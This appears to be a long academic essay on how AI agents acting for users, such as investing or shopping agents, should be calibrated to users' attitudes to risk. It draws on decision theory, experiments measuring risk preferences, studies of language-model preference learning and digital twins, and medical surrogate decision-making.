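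Repetition can matter for a single user too. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people who would refuse one coin toss for a gain of $1,000 or a loss of $750 would accept a hundred of them. The same is true of the cautious saver. If only the total matters, a person with r(p) = p² will refuse the 180/60 gamble alone or in a series of up to 11 independent gambles. With 12 or more, they would rather take the whole series than receive 110 each time.

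An agent that predicted each of the saver's choices separately could be right every time and still leave them with a series of safe options that they would have rejected as a package. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar danger with agents that learn from ratings. If a cautious user rewards every safe investment, the agent learns to make only safe investments, and over the years the user ends up with far lower returns. So a developer who wants to respect a user's attitude to risk has to decide whether to predict the user's choice about a single trade or about a policy for a year of trades. Predicting the policy seems better for an agent that trades every week, but when an agent buys a house, there is only one decision to predict.

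Thoma doesn't settle the moral proxy problem in general. Designing for users can produce worse results overall. Taking the designer's perspective gives companies control over decisions that people used to make for themselves, and leaves users with choices they wouldn't have made. Saying that users and designers share responsibility doesn't help, because someone still has to decide whether to consider one choice or the whole series. Thoma also points out that developers usually build artificial agents to maximise the expected value of some objective, which makes the agents risk-neutral towards that objective. Developers who have never thought about risk attitudes have therefore probably adopted the designer's perspective already.

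### The attitude people have and the one they want

Even when the agent clearly acts for its user, an accurate prediction of the user's choice may not be the right guide. Makins describes a patient who always makes cautious choices about health but dislikes this because it rules out benefits that require risk. Another patient habitually takes risks and regards this as foolhardy. Makins thinks it would be a serious mistake for doctors to copy either patient's habits, and that they should defer to the attitude to risk that a patient endorses on reflection.

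The intrinsic account's definition of harm can conflict with the recommendation drawn from it, that developers calibrate an agent to predict the user's choices. Suppose a saver chooses as if r(p) = p² but wishes they were bolder, with an exponent of only 1.2. By the attitude they endorse, the 180/60 gamble is worth about 112, slightly more than the sure 110. An agent that predicts this saver correctly will take the 110, but it will then be acting on a risk function that the saver rejects, which the intrinsic account, as worded, counts as a harm.

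Makins argues that autonomy and well-being, which support deference in general, also support deference to the attitudes a person endorses. On one influential view, which Makins takes from Gerald Dworkin, autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or try to change them. As for well-being, a smoker who is trying to quit badly wants a cigarette, but it isn't plausible that smoking it makes their life better. Appealing to endorsement also helps if risk attitudes are not desires, as Buchak holds, because people can still have desires about them.

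Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, distinguishes patients who endorse their own attitude to risk from those who wish for a different one, two cases that Makins treats together. Kelley accepts that autonomy and well-being may support deference in the first case but finds it less clear that they do in the second. The saver who wishes to be bolder is still cautious, and may well react as a cautious person would if the gamble leaves them with 60. But someone who hires an agent partly to overcome their own timidity has a good reason to want it to be bolder than they are.

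It can also be very hard to find out what people endorse. Debrabander (2023), in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, notes that Makins's proposal assumes that we can reliably trace patients' attitudes to risk. Many users will never have thought about whether they are too cautious, and may make up an answer when a developer asks. Others may wish to be bolder but, on further reflection, disapprove of that wish because they see it as a passing fashion, so there is no obvious point at which a developer should stop asking.

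Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk*, discusses mental health care. Deferring to a patient's attitude to risk can replace a fuller curiosity about what the patient wants, and Tumilty thinks this curiosity does more for both autonomy and well-being. For an agent, that might mean finding out what the user's savings are for. A user who says they need 100 for a deposit next June tells the agent more than one who says "I'm cautious", because needing the deposit is a reason to avoid any gamble that might pay 60.

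Makins (2023), in *Defending deference*, divides the criticisms of deference into those about how far it should go and those about how anyone could know which attitude to defer to. Makins observes that theories that tie well-being or autonomy too closely to people's actual preferences have to deal with preferences that seem obviously bad for the people who hold them. This is a good reason not to calibrate an agent to behaviour alone. But a developer who moves away from users' behaviour can easily mistake the company's idea of sensible investing for what the users would endorse.

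Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a related distinction between stated preferences, the revealed preferences that best explain what a person does, and the deep preferences that would best serve the person's values. They set deep preferences aside because those are the hardest to discover, and think a developer who wants to serve them should use fixed limits. Fixed limits work well enough for a foolhardy user, who can ask in a calm moment for a limit on bets, but they won't make a timid user bolder. For the timid user, the simplest solution is an optional setting that makes the agent somewhat bolder than the user has been in the past.

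### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

A developer has to give the agent some initial attitude to risk even when a new user has no record. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this with choosing between two tests for tuberculosis. One misses 10% of cases and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, while the other misses 1% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Neither is more accurate in general, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to leave a sick person untreated or to treat a healthy one.

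Buchak has proposed a rule for the corresponding choice about risk. We should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Buchak also applies the rule to groups, where it means deferring to the most cautious reasonable member. The rule would make most agents much more cautious than they are now, at least with new users.

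Buchak supports this with an example, which suggests that we need people's consent to expose them to danger but not to protect them from it. A carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need every passenger's permission to drive anyway, but would need nobody's permission to fix the seatbelts and be late, even if it turned out that every passenger would have preferred to ride without seatbelts.

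The example is persuasive, but one of its two mistakes is much worse than the other. One could get a passenger killed, while the other would at worst make people late for work. Suppose instead that the delay would make a passenger miss the only flight to see a dying parent. It would then be natural to ask before fixing the seatbelts. So the example may show only that we should avoid the larger mistake when we can't ask, not that we should always choose cautiously.

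Clatterbuck and colleagues challenge Buchak's rule by arguing that missed gains should count. If they are right, the rule already assumes a cautious attitude and can't be a neutral way of choosing between attitudes. In the savings example, the rule also allows the larger of the two mistakes, judged by the users' own rankings. A bold user with r(p) = √p values the 180/60 gamble at about 145, so an agent that takes the safe 110 leaves that user about 35 short, while an agent that gambles for the cautious user leaves that user 20 short. If a developer had one user of each kind and wanted to avoid the larger shortfall, the agent should gamble.

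But cautious people are more common than bold ones. In the Holt and Laury experiments, between 6% and 15% of participants sought risk, and far more avoided it. Within the ranges reported, the mix least favourable to caution is 56% cautious, 29% risk-neutral and 15% bold. If all the cautious users have r(p) = p² and all the bold ones have r(p) = √p, playing safe leaves the risk-neutral users 10 short and the bold ones 35 short, an average of about 8 across all users. Gambling leaves the cautious ones 20 short, an average of about 11. So a developer could defend a safe default here without assuming that losses matter more than missed gains. But the margin is small, and it would shrink or disappear if many cautious users were only slightly cautious. The comparison also depends on the assumption that a shortfall of 10 matters equally to everyone.

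This argument supports a cautious default only where the figures favor caution, while Buchak's rule requires much more caution. If r(p) = p³ is the most cautious reasonable attitude, an agent that follows the rule will choose a sure 110 over an even chance of 60 or 440, because it values the gamble at 107.5. The gamble's average payoff is 250, so a risk-neutral user would lose 140 on average because of someone else's caution. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to say where reasonable caution ends, and a small change in that limit can greatly reduce most users' average payoff.

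The exception for known attitudes also needs interpretation, because an agent usually learns about its user gradually. If the user accepts three risky investments in a row, the agent has some evidence that they are bold, but hardly knowledge. A sensible developer would let the default weaken as the evidence builds up, and would also let the user end the uncertainty by answering a question. Thoma finds Buchak's rule attractive for agents that act for individual users when nobody knows the users' attitudes and the users can't change the settings, but an agent that can message its user should rarely be in that situation.

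### Filtering out what the user would reject

The minimal version of calibration needs a filter that recognises the actions a user would reject. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and its user would reject 50 of them. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest stops 45 of the 50, but also flags about 48 of the 950 acceptable actions. The user is much better protected, since the share of unflagged actions they would reject falls from one in 20 to about one in 180, but slightly more than half of the flags are false alarms.

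To measure how much these errors matter, suppose that every proposed action is a gamble and the alternative is always a sure 110. Each of the 50 gambles the user would reject is the same even chance of 180 or 60 as before, which the user with r(p) = p² values at 90. Each of the other 950 is an even chance of 280 or 60, which this user values at 115 and would accept. Assume for now that the agent takes the 110 whenever the filter flags a gamble.

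| Effect of the filter | By the user's own ranking | In average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 45 rejected gambles | +900 | −450 |
| Stops 47.5 acceptable gambles | −237.5 | −2,850 |
| Total | +662.5 | −3,300 |

On the revised intrinsic account, the filter is clearly worth having if we go by how strongly the user prefers one option to another. If we only count mismatches, it does slightly worse than no filter. Without it, the agent makes 50 choices that the user would reject. With it, the agent makes 52.5, taking 5 unwanted gambles and turning down 47.5 that the user wanted. A defender of the account therefore can't treat every mismatch as equally bad. Strength of preference isn't the same as the size of a harm, as we have seen, but a developer needs some measure of size to tell whether a filter helps.

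A defender of the instrumental account can read the same figures in three ways. If only a result below 110 counts as a harm, the filter prevents about 46 losses of 50 each, but a filter that stopped all 1,000 gambles would be better still, which can't be right for a user who wants most of them. If missed gains count too, the filter does more harm than good, because it leaves the user 3,300 worse off on average. If exposure to danger is the harm, the filter screens for the wrong thing. Both gambles carry an even chance of leaving the user with 60, so if one is unreasonably dangerous, the other probably is too, unless the larger prize justifies the risk. A developer who accepts this third reading would do better to build a filter that screens for ruinous losses, whether or not the user would mind the risk.

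The two kinds of filter would often block different actions. Take a user who hates risking a noisy hotel room but is keen to put everything into a single cryptocurrency. A filter for rejected actions would stop an agent from booking this user a cheap room with a one-in-five chance of street noise, but it would allow the cryptocurrency investment. A filter for danger would allow the booking and block the investment.

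### When the agent should ask

Stopping every flagged action is wasteful if the agent can ask the user instead. A question takes some of the user's time and attention. Asking is worthwhile if that burden is smaller than both the expected loss from going ahead and the expected loss from stopping.

In the example, a flagged gamble has a 49% chance of being one the user would reject. By the user's ranking, the loss is 20 if the agent takes a gamble the user would reject, and 5 if it stops when the user would accept. The expected loss is therefore about 9.7 if the agent goes ahead without asking and about 2.6 if it stops. So the agent should ask if the loss to the user from a question is less than 2.6, and otherwise it should stop. A gamble that the filter has passed has only about a 0.55% chance of rejection, so the expected loss from going ahead is about 0.11. If the loss from a question is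 1, the agent should ask about flagged gambles and take the rest without asking. If the stakes are a hundred times higher, the expected loss from taking a passed gamble is about 11, and the agent should ask about those as well.

On the instrumental account, the agent should ask when the user's answer could prevent a serious loss, for example because the user knows that the rent is due next week. It has no reason to ask merely because the user might dislike a reasonable risk. Someone who cares mainly about the user's authority would want the agent to ask more often than either account supports, since even a perfect prediction of the user's answer doesn't give the agent permission.

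All of this assumes that the user reads the question and thinks about it. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against relying on this, citing the case of an Uber self-driving test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the same route more than 70 times. The car detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the collision but alerted her only 0.2 seconds before it. Investigators found that the probable cause was her distraction by a phone, and said such behaviour was typical of people who supervise automated systems. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval is genuine only if the user has enough information about what the agent is doing and enough time to consider it. A developer who asks for approval at the last second may gain some legal protection without taking care of the user.

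An agent that shops or invests can usually give its user more than 0.2 seconds, but the user's attention may still wander. In the example, more than half of the questions concern gambles that the user is happy with, so the user gets used to pressing "yes". If they come to approve a third of the rejected gambles without reading, 15 of the 45 that the filter caught will go ahead, each with the user's recorded approval. Adding the 5 that the filter missed makes 20 unwanted gambles. A developer can reduce the number of questions by flagging fewer gambles, though the filter will then miss more unwanted ones, or by asking about a month's investments at once. Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest asking after a bad result. The agent could tell the user that the outcome had a 20% chance of happening, and ask whether it should go on making similar decisions. Asking then can't undo the loss, but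 the user is likely to be paying attention.

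## How well a user's risky choices can be predicted

An agent can avoid the gambles its user would reject only if it can identify them. Its developer might ask users how they feel about risk, or infer their attitudes from their past choices. Psychologists and economists have used both methods for decades, and the two often give different results.

### Ten pairs of lotteries

The best-known test comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants chose between two options in each of ten pairs. Option A paid either $2.00 or $1.60, while the riskier option B paid either $3.85 or $0.10. In the first pair, both options had a 10% chance of the higher payment. The chance rose by 10 percentage points with each pair until the higher payment was certain. Most participants started with A and later switched to B. A person who cares only about the average payoff picks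 A four times before switching, so picking A more often indicates caution and picking it less often indicates boldness.

Participants made the choices for real money at these stakes. Many also made them with every payment multiplied by 20, sometimes for real money and sometimes hypothetically.

| Stakes | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real money, original payments | 8% | 26% | 66% |
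| Hypothetical, 20 times larger | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Real money, 20 times larger | 6% | 13% | 81% |

The cautious user in the savings example, who values money linearly and has r(p) = p², would make six safe choices. For this user, B is better than A once 3.35 × p² is more than 1.50, which first happens when the chance of the higher payment is 70%. A user who values money linearly would make the same choices if r(p) were p raised to any power between about 1.57 and 2.25, and so would a user who maximizes expected utility and values money at its square root. The test therefore can't distinguish a person who dislikes risk from one who gets less out of each extra dollar, which is how the two coffee drinkers described earlier differ.

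The test is also too coarse to settle some choices. Someone who values money linearly and makes five safe choices has an exponent between about 1.16 and 1.57, but they would take the 180/60 gamble over a sure 110 only if their exponent were below about 1.26. At the original stakes, 26% of participants made exactly five safe choices, and an agent couldn't tell from that result whether to take the gamble for people like them.

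Real stakes make many people more cautious. Of the 93 people who faced the larger payments both hypothetically and for real, 44 were more cautious with real money and only 7 were less cautious. When payments were 90 times the original, 6 of 18 people refused option B until its higher payment was certain. Holt and Laury conclude that people typically underestimate how far they will go to avoid risk. A developer who asks new users about imaginary bets will probably underestimate their caution too.

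The effect of the stakes also makes it harder to describe each user with a single risk function. If a person had one risk function and valued money linearly, multiplying every payment by 20 wouldn't change their switching point. The participants' switching points did move, so either their attitude to risk changed with the stakes or they didn't value money linearly. An agent that learned its user's caution from $3 bets would have to adjust its estimate before managing their pension.

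### One question for 22,000 people

A much simpler method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analysed the answers of about 22,000 adults in a representative German survey. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% of people chose 0.

To check whether the answers predicted real choices, Dohmen and colleagues put the same question to another 450 Germans and then offered them real gambles. Each person made a series of choices between an even chance of €300 or nothing and a sure sum, which rose from zero to €190. A person with r(p) = p² would start taking the sure money at €80. About 78% of the participants were risk-averse, and those who had described themselves as more willing to take risks needed a larger sure sum, on average, to give up the gamble. This remained true after the researchers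 accounted for age, sex, height, income and many other characteristics. It is good evidence that the question measures something real, but predictions about any one person can still be far off even when the average difference between groups is reliable.

The survey also asked about willingness to take risks in driving, finance, sport, careers and health. Answers for different areas correlated at about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The general question predicted behaviour in every area, but the question about a particular area usually predicted behaviour there better. For example, a person whose answer about financial risks was one standard deviation higher was about 34% more likely to live in a household that owned shares. A developer building an investment agent should therefore ask users about their willingness to take risks with investments.

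In the same survey, women, older people and shorter people were less willing to take risks on average, but sex, age and height together explained only about 12% of the variation in answers. Adding income, wealth, education, occupation, religion and other details raised this to 17%. A developer who calibrated an agent to users' demographics would therefore miss most of the differences in their willingness to take risks.

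### How far the measures agree

If people have a single attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from 579,114 people and 358 measures. In some measures, people rated how willing they were to take risks. In others, they reported how often they did risky things such as smoking, and in the rest they chose between gambles or took risks in a game.

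For each kind of measure, the table shows the reliability (roughly, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error) and the average correlation between measures of that kind.

| Kind of measure | Reliability | Correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

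These figures are low. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites common rules of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more, and that a measure's results should correlate at about 0.8 when the same people take it again a week or two later. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and of around 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds.

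That is a weak relationship. Suppose Ann scores as more cautious than Ben on one measure. If scores follow a bell curve, a second measure that has a correlation of 0.17 with the first would put them in the same order about 55% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure would be about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

People's stated willingness to take risks is nearly as stable over time as their scores on major personality traits, and it is most stable in middle age. But choice tasks, which most resemble the decisions an investment agent would make, are the least reliable measures. Even those about investments had a reliability of only 0.33, and those about insurance 0.21.

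### Poor measurement or no settled attitude

One explanation is that people have a definite attitude to risk and the tests measure it badly. Someone might misread a lottery, get bored or make an arithmetic mistake. Longer tests are more reliable, as we would expect if some of the problem is random error.

But random error doesn't seem to explain why the measures disagree so much. If stated willingness and choice tasks measured the same thing, with only random error separating them, the reliabilities in the table would imply a correlation of about 0.39, but the actual correlation is about a quarter of that. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered much more whether the two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life.

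People may have different attitudes to risk in different areas, such as money and health. This would make developers' work harder, because an agent would have to learn about each area separately, but it wouldn't undermine the intrinsic account. Someone who is bold on a ski slope and careful with a pension still rejects particular gambles with the pension.

The intrinsic account is harder to defend if people have no settled attitude to risk even within one area and form one only when asked. There is some evidence for this. Holt and Laury note that people tend to ask a high price for a gamble they own and offer a low price for one they don't, so the same person looks bold as a seller and cautious as a buyer.

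Suppose a user would pay no more than 90 for the 180/60 gamble, but wouldn't sell it for less than 125 if they already had it. They would refuse to swap a sure 110 for the gamble, and would also refuse to swap the gamble for a sure 110. The account could treat both refusals as valid, which would mean the agent should leave things as they are. But if the money has just arrived and the user has neither option yet, there may be no fact about which one they would reject, in which case a more accurate prediction wouldn't help.

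A defender can reply that people's attitudes to risk are usually unsettled only within limits. Only 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants ever switched back from the riskier option to the safer one in their first set of choices. When participants repeated the test later in the same session, almost half of those who had faced large real stakes made the same number of safe choices, and most of the others changed by only one. Suppose a user makes five safe choices one day and six the next. If they value money linearly, then on both days they would refuse an even chance of 150 or 60 when offered a sure 110 instead, but would accept an even chance of 400 or 60 over the same sure amount. Their answer might change only for gambles between these two. This suggests that an agent can respect clear rejections even if its user has no exact risk function.

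The defender could also let users decide how much risk to accept. A person with no fixed view about investment risk can adopt one by telling the agent never to risk more than a tenth of their savings. This gives the agent a definite rule, although it is then following the user's decision rather than predicting it.

Unsettled attitudes cause a smaller problem for the instrumental account. If we measure a loss against what the user would have chosen, and there is no fact about that, the size of the loss is unclear. But a defender of the account can use another baseline, such as the safe option or an ordinary index fund, and still hold that harm is loss.

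### Three ways to fit an agent

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three ways of fitting an agent to a user, each of which needs different information. In imitation learning, the agent learns from what the user has done. It might copy the behaviour directly, so a user who has always reached the airport three hours early gets a taxi three hours before every flight. Or it might try to work out why the user does this and apply the reason to new situations. If the user mainly fears missing the last flight of the day, the agent could allow less time when another flight leaves an hour later.

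The main advantage of predicting a user's choices from their past decisions is that those decisions were real. But a record of decisions often leaves out the options the user turned down. A brokerage account shows that someone bought a bond fund, but not whether they considered shares or just accepted a colleague's recommendation. The purchase might be evidence of caution, or it might reveal little about their attitude to risk.

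The user can also instruct the agent in words. This is easy, and it works well for people who know what they want and can express it. *AlphaAgents* (2025) describes investment agents instructed to have different levels of risk tolerance. A risk-averse agent recommended selling a company's shares because their price was volatile, while the risk-neutral version recommended buying. But agents instructed to seek risk behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral ones, so the researchers left them out of the final evaluation. A user of such an agent who wants to take risks could describe their attitude accurately and still not get the agent they asked for.

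In preference modelling, the user compares options and the agent looks for a rule that would explain the rankings. An agent booking travel might offer one trip that takes 14 or 16 hours and another that takes 8 or 20, then change the odds of each duration until the user switches trips. This is close to Holt and Laury's method and has the same weaknesses. People tire of long lists of gambles, and their hypothetical choices poorly predict what they do when the stakes are real.

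Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore favoured the broad, self-reported classes described earlier. If a user answers 0 or 1 to the general question about risk, the agent might get them to the airport six hours before an international flight. It might get a user who answers 4, 5 or 6 there three hours early, and one who answers 9 or 10 one hour early. The agent could then adjust to the user's behaviour in each area of life, without applying what it learned about flights to investments or health.

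The newer data on reliability partly support this choice, because people's descriptions of themselves are much more stable than their choices in tasks and so give the developer a firmer starting point. But these descriptions are very poor predictors of those choices. A user may answer 5 every year and still make investment choices that the developer would not have predicted from that answer.

Automated investment services already work much like this, and their record isn't encouraging. *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a client fills in a questionnaire and software assigns them to a risk category, each with its own portfolio. Researchers have found that some questions had no visible effect on the category, and that different services could give the same client the same risk label but substantially different portfolios. At one service, investors who had previously held only shares kept the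 default portfolio, which was half in shares. They may have wanted a more cautious portfolio, or just not have changed the setting.

Better software can't solve every problem of this kind. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) proves that if an AI system has the same information about two clients, but no portfolio is best for both, it can't use that information alone to guarantee the best portfolio to more than one of them. Suppose two savers both answer 5, but one has r(p) = p² and the other r(p) = p^1.2. The first would take the sure 110 over the 180/60 gamble and the second would take the gamble, so an agent that knows only the 5 must choose wrongly for one of them.

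### Learning from a person's choices

The agent could learn more by watching what each saver does. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024, updated April 2026), Kim, Kovach and colleagues tested how well language models do this. They simulated users who divided a budget between two assets, one that paid out if a fair coin landed heads and the other if it landed tails. The models saw up to 125 of a user's past decisions and then recommended how to divide 25 new budgets.

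Two numbers determined each simulated user's choices. One was how quickly the value of extra money declined. The other, which economists call disappointment aversion, was how much additional weight the user gave to the worse outcome. Kim and colleagues write it as β, and the better side of the coin gets a weight of

1 / (2 + β)

This weight plays the same role as r(½) in Buchak's theory. When β is zero, the weight is one half, so both sides count equally. The cautious saver with r(p) = p² gives the better side a weight of one quarter, which corresponds to a β of 2. Kim and colleagues tested β only up to 0.9, so this saver puts more weight on the worse outcome than any of their simulated users.

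For a user with fairly typical preferences, GPT-5's recommendations were within about 5% of the ideal ones after it had seen only five decisions, and seeing 125 didn't improve them. But GPT-5 was much better at learning how users valued extra money than at learning how much extra weight they gave to the worse outcome (β). For a typical user, its estimate of β stayed near zero however many decisions it saw, so it largely missed the part of the user's caution that a risk function represents. Claude learned both parts for most of the simulated users, while Gemini did best with those who gave the worse outcome a lot of extra weight.

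Three standard machine-learning methods also learned both parts well and kept improving as they saw more decisions. The choices contained the necessary information, so the task is possible even though GPT-5 failed at it. A developer could use a small statistical model to learn the user's attitude to risk and a language model for everything else. The main limitation is that the simulated users never get tired or contradict themselves, so real people will be harder to learn from.

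In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment with real people, described earlier, a person's past choices were only slightly more useful to an agent than their written instructions.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied shopping, where the risk is buying the wrong thing. They wrote 270 cases in which an agent had found a plausible hotel room or item of clothing. The cases differed in how much the agent knew about the item, whether the purchase was refundable, how the price compared with the shopper's usual limit and whether there was time pressure. Fifteen people each played a shopper and decided whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy.

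People drew the line in different places, but each person was fairly consistent. After seeing 30 to 40 of a person's decisions, a simple learning program predicted their other decisions with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. The program did better than every combination of language model and instructions that Shimizu and colleagues tried, even when they picked the best of 80 combinations for each person afterwards.

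This is the most encouraging result for calibration so far, but the test was small. Fourteen of the fifteen people judged only 60 cases each, which left 20 to 30 for checking the predictions. They also judged purchases for imaginary shoppers, with none of their own money at stake. What the program learned from someone's decisions about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, which fits the evidence that people's attitudes to risk differ between areas of life.

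### Digital twins and people's own consistency

Another approach is to build a digital twin, a language model that is given information about one person and answers new questions as that person would. A developer could then ask the twin, instead of the user, whether the user would accept a gamble.

To judge a twin, we need to know how consistent the real person is. Researchers often ask people the same questions again about two weeks later and divide the twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 Americans, including a retest for this purpose. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from these answers were right about 72% of the time, or 88% as often as people matched their own earlier answers. This implies people gave the same answer about 82% of the time.

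*Synthetic Personalities* also reports results from an earlier project that built twins of over 1,000 people from interviews. On questions from a large American social survey, these twins scored 0.83 relative to people's own consistency, and 0.86 when also given survey answers. Twins given only demographic details scored 0.74, so the interviews helped, but much of the accuracy came from information about what similar people tend to say. In economic games, the interview twins scored only 0.66. Those games mostly tested generosity and trust, but they required people to make choices, as investing does, and not just give opinions.

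A twin can predict a person's choices more accurately than the person's own repeated answers match, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that it knows its user perfectly. Suppose someone picks the safe option 80% of the time, at random. Two of their answers to the same question will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A twin that always predicts the safe option will be right 80% of the time and score about 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68). It is also unclear what perfect knowledge of this user would involve. If the agent picks the safe option on a day when the user would have gambled, it follows their usual preference but goes against what they would have done that day. Defenders of the intrinsic account need to say which of these matters. The usual preference seems the better choice, for the same reason that we don't think a friend has let us down by ordering our favourite dish on the one evening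 we would have wanted something else.

Digital twins also tend to make people look more alike than they are. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that on one scale of thinking style, the twins averaged 3.573 and the real people 3.579. But the twins' scores consistently varied less, perhaps because the language model pulled their scores towards the middle. If the same happens with attitudes to risk, the twins will be least accurate for very cautious and very bold users, who would object most to an agent that takes an average amount of risk.

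Language models can also misjudge people's average caution. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini demographic details of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked the models to predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people actually made. For participants in Nanjing and Hong Kong, the predictions were less accurate when the prompt was in Chinese. These models are old, but the result shows why developers should check predictions against real choices in every language the agent uses.

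A high score may also overstate how well a program predicts people's choices. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers and real people did the same online shopping tasks. The simulated customers scored 0.9 out of 1 for matching people's decisions about whether to buy. The score was F1, which is high when a program identifies most of the real purchases and predicts few false ones. But if 82% of the people bought something, a program that always predicted a purchase would also score 0.9. The simulated customers also chose different products from the people, and picked the same products as each other about twice as often as the people did.

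A twin may be able to flag the predictions it is likely to get wrong. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes twins that answered surveys for online workers and left low-confidence questions to the workers themselves. On a 7-point scale, the twins' predictions were off by an average of 1.22 points overall and 0.97 points when confidence was high. Always answering 4 would be off by about 1.7 points if people used all seven answers equally often, and by less if they preferred the middle. The high-confidence predictions were more accurate, but not accurate enough for a user to let the twin handle an important decision without checking.

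### Whether broad classes are still the best choice

In 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues predicted that matching users to a few ready-made agents might work better than relying only on learning, though they allowed that new methods combining several kinds of information could change this. Newer evidence suggests they were too pessimistic about learning when an agent does one kind of task and sees its user make dozens of choices. Shimizu and colleagues found that they could predict the choices of people with different risk thresholds from a few dozen of each person's own decisions. A handful of ready-made agents would have missed many of the differences between these people.

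They still seem right to be pessimistic about measuring someone's general attitude to risk and using it everywhere. Different measures agree less well than a developer would need, and what Shimizu and colleagues' program learned about clothes didn't help it with hotels. These findings also support their advice to start with a broad class and then learn about each area separately.

Even good predictions may not be enough for a filter that blocks what the user would reject. In the earlier example, the user would reject 50 of 1,000 proposed actions. A filter that correctly judges 79% of the actions the user would reject and 79% of those the user would accept would catch about 40 of the 50, but it would also flag about 200 of the other 950. More than four out of five flags would be false alarms. A filter that always predicts acceptance would be right 95% of the time but block nothing. To learn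 whether calibration protects users, a developer should therefore measure how many unwanted actions the agent catches and how many acceptable ones it blocks, because overall accuracy can hide both.

### How well relatives predict patients' choices

A similar problem arises in medicine, where a relative often has to decide what a patient who can't communicate would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 studies that tested how well relatives and other representatives predict patients' choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and their representatives tried to guess the answers. The studies included 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, and the review found that the representatives were right about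 68% of the time.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that patients' representatives are no more reliable than chance. This is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But someone who always guessed the most popular answer might do about as well as many relatives, without knowing the patient. Even people who have lived together for decades can evidently be wrong about each other's choices in a third of cases, so Ellis and Huang's agent, which matched 74% of a stranger's choices between lotteries, didn't do badly. The comparison is rough because lotteries and life support are so different.

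The same article also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A prediction that matches what someone said last year may therefore be wrong about what they would want now.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor, a computer program that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would use large surveys to estimate what a patient would want from characteristics such as age, education and religion. This is a medical version of demographic calibration, and critics have raised the same worry about treating people as members of groups. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that would use a language model and information about the individual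 patient.

The case for personalising predictions is strongest when medical facts alone don't settle the choice. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that there is often no single best treatment, so the decision depends on how the patient would weigh the risks against the benefits. Two patients with the same illness and prospects may reasonably choose differently. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than their representatives do.

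Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised version faces a dilemma. If a patient's e-mails and messages contain real evidence of what they would want, doctors and relatives can read that evidence themselves, with more of its context than a language model would preserve. If they contain no such evidence, the program will produce something that sounds like the patient but at best reflects what similar people want.

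The first half of the dilemma is less convincing for everyday attitudes to risk. A message that says "never put me on a ventilator" is clear, while a single decision to pay extra for a refundable hotel room shows very little. But forty such decisions together may reveal a pattern that neither the user nor a relative would notice by reading through them, and statistical programs are good at finding such patterns. The second half applies fully to a new user whose agent knows only their age, sex and occupation, although this user, unlike the patient, can answer a question.
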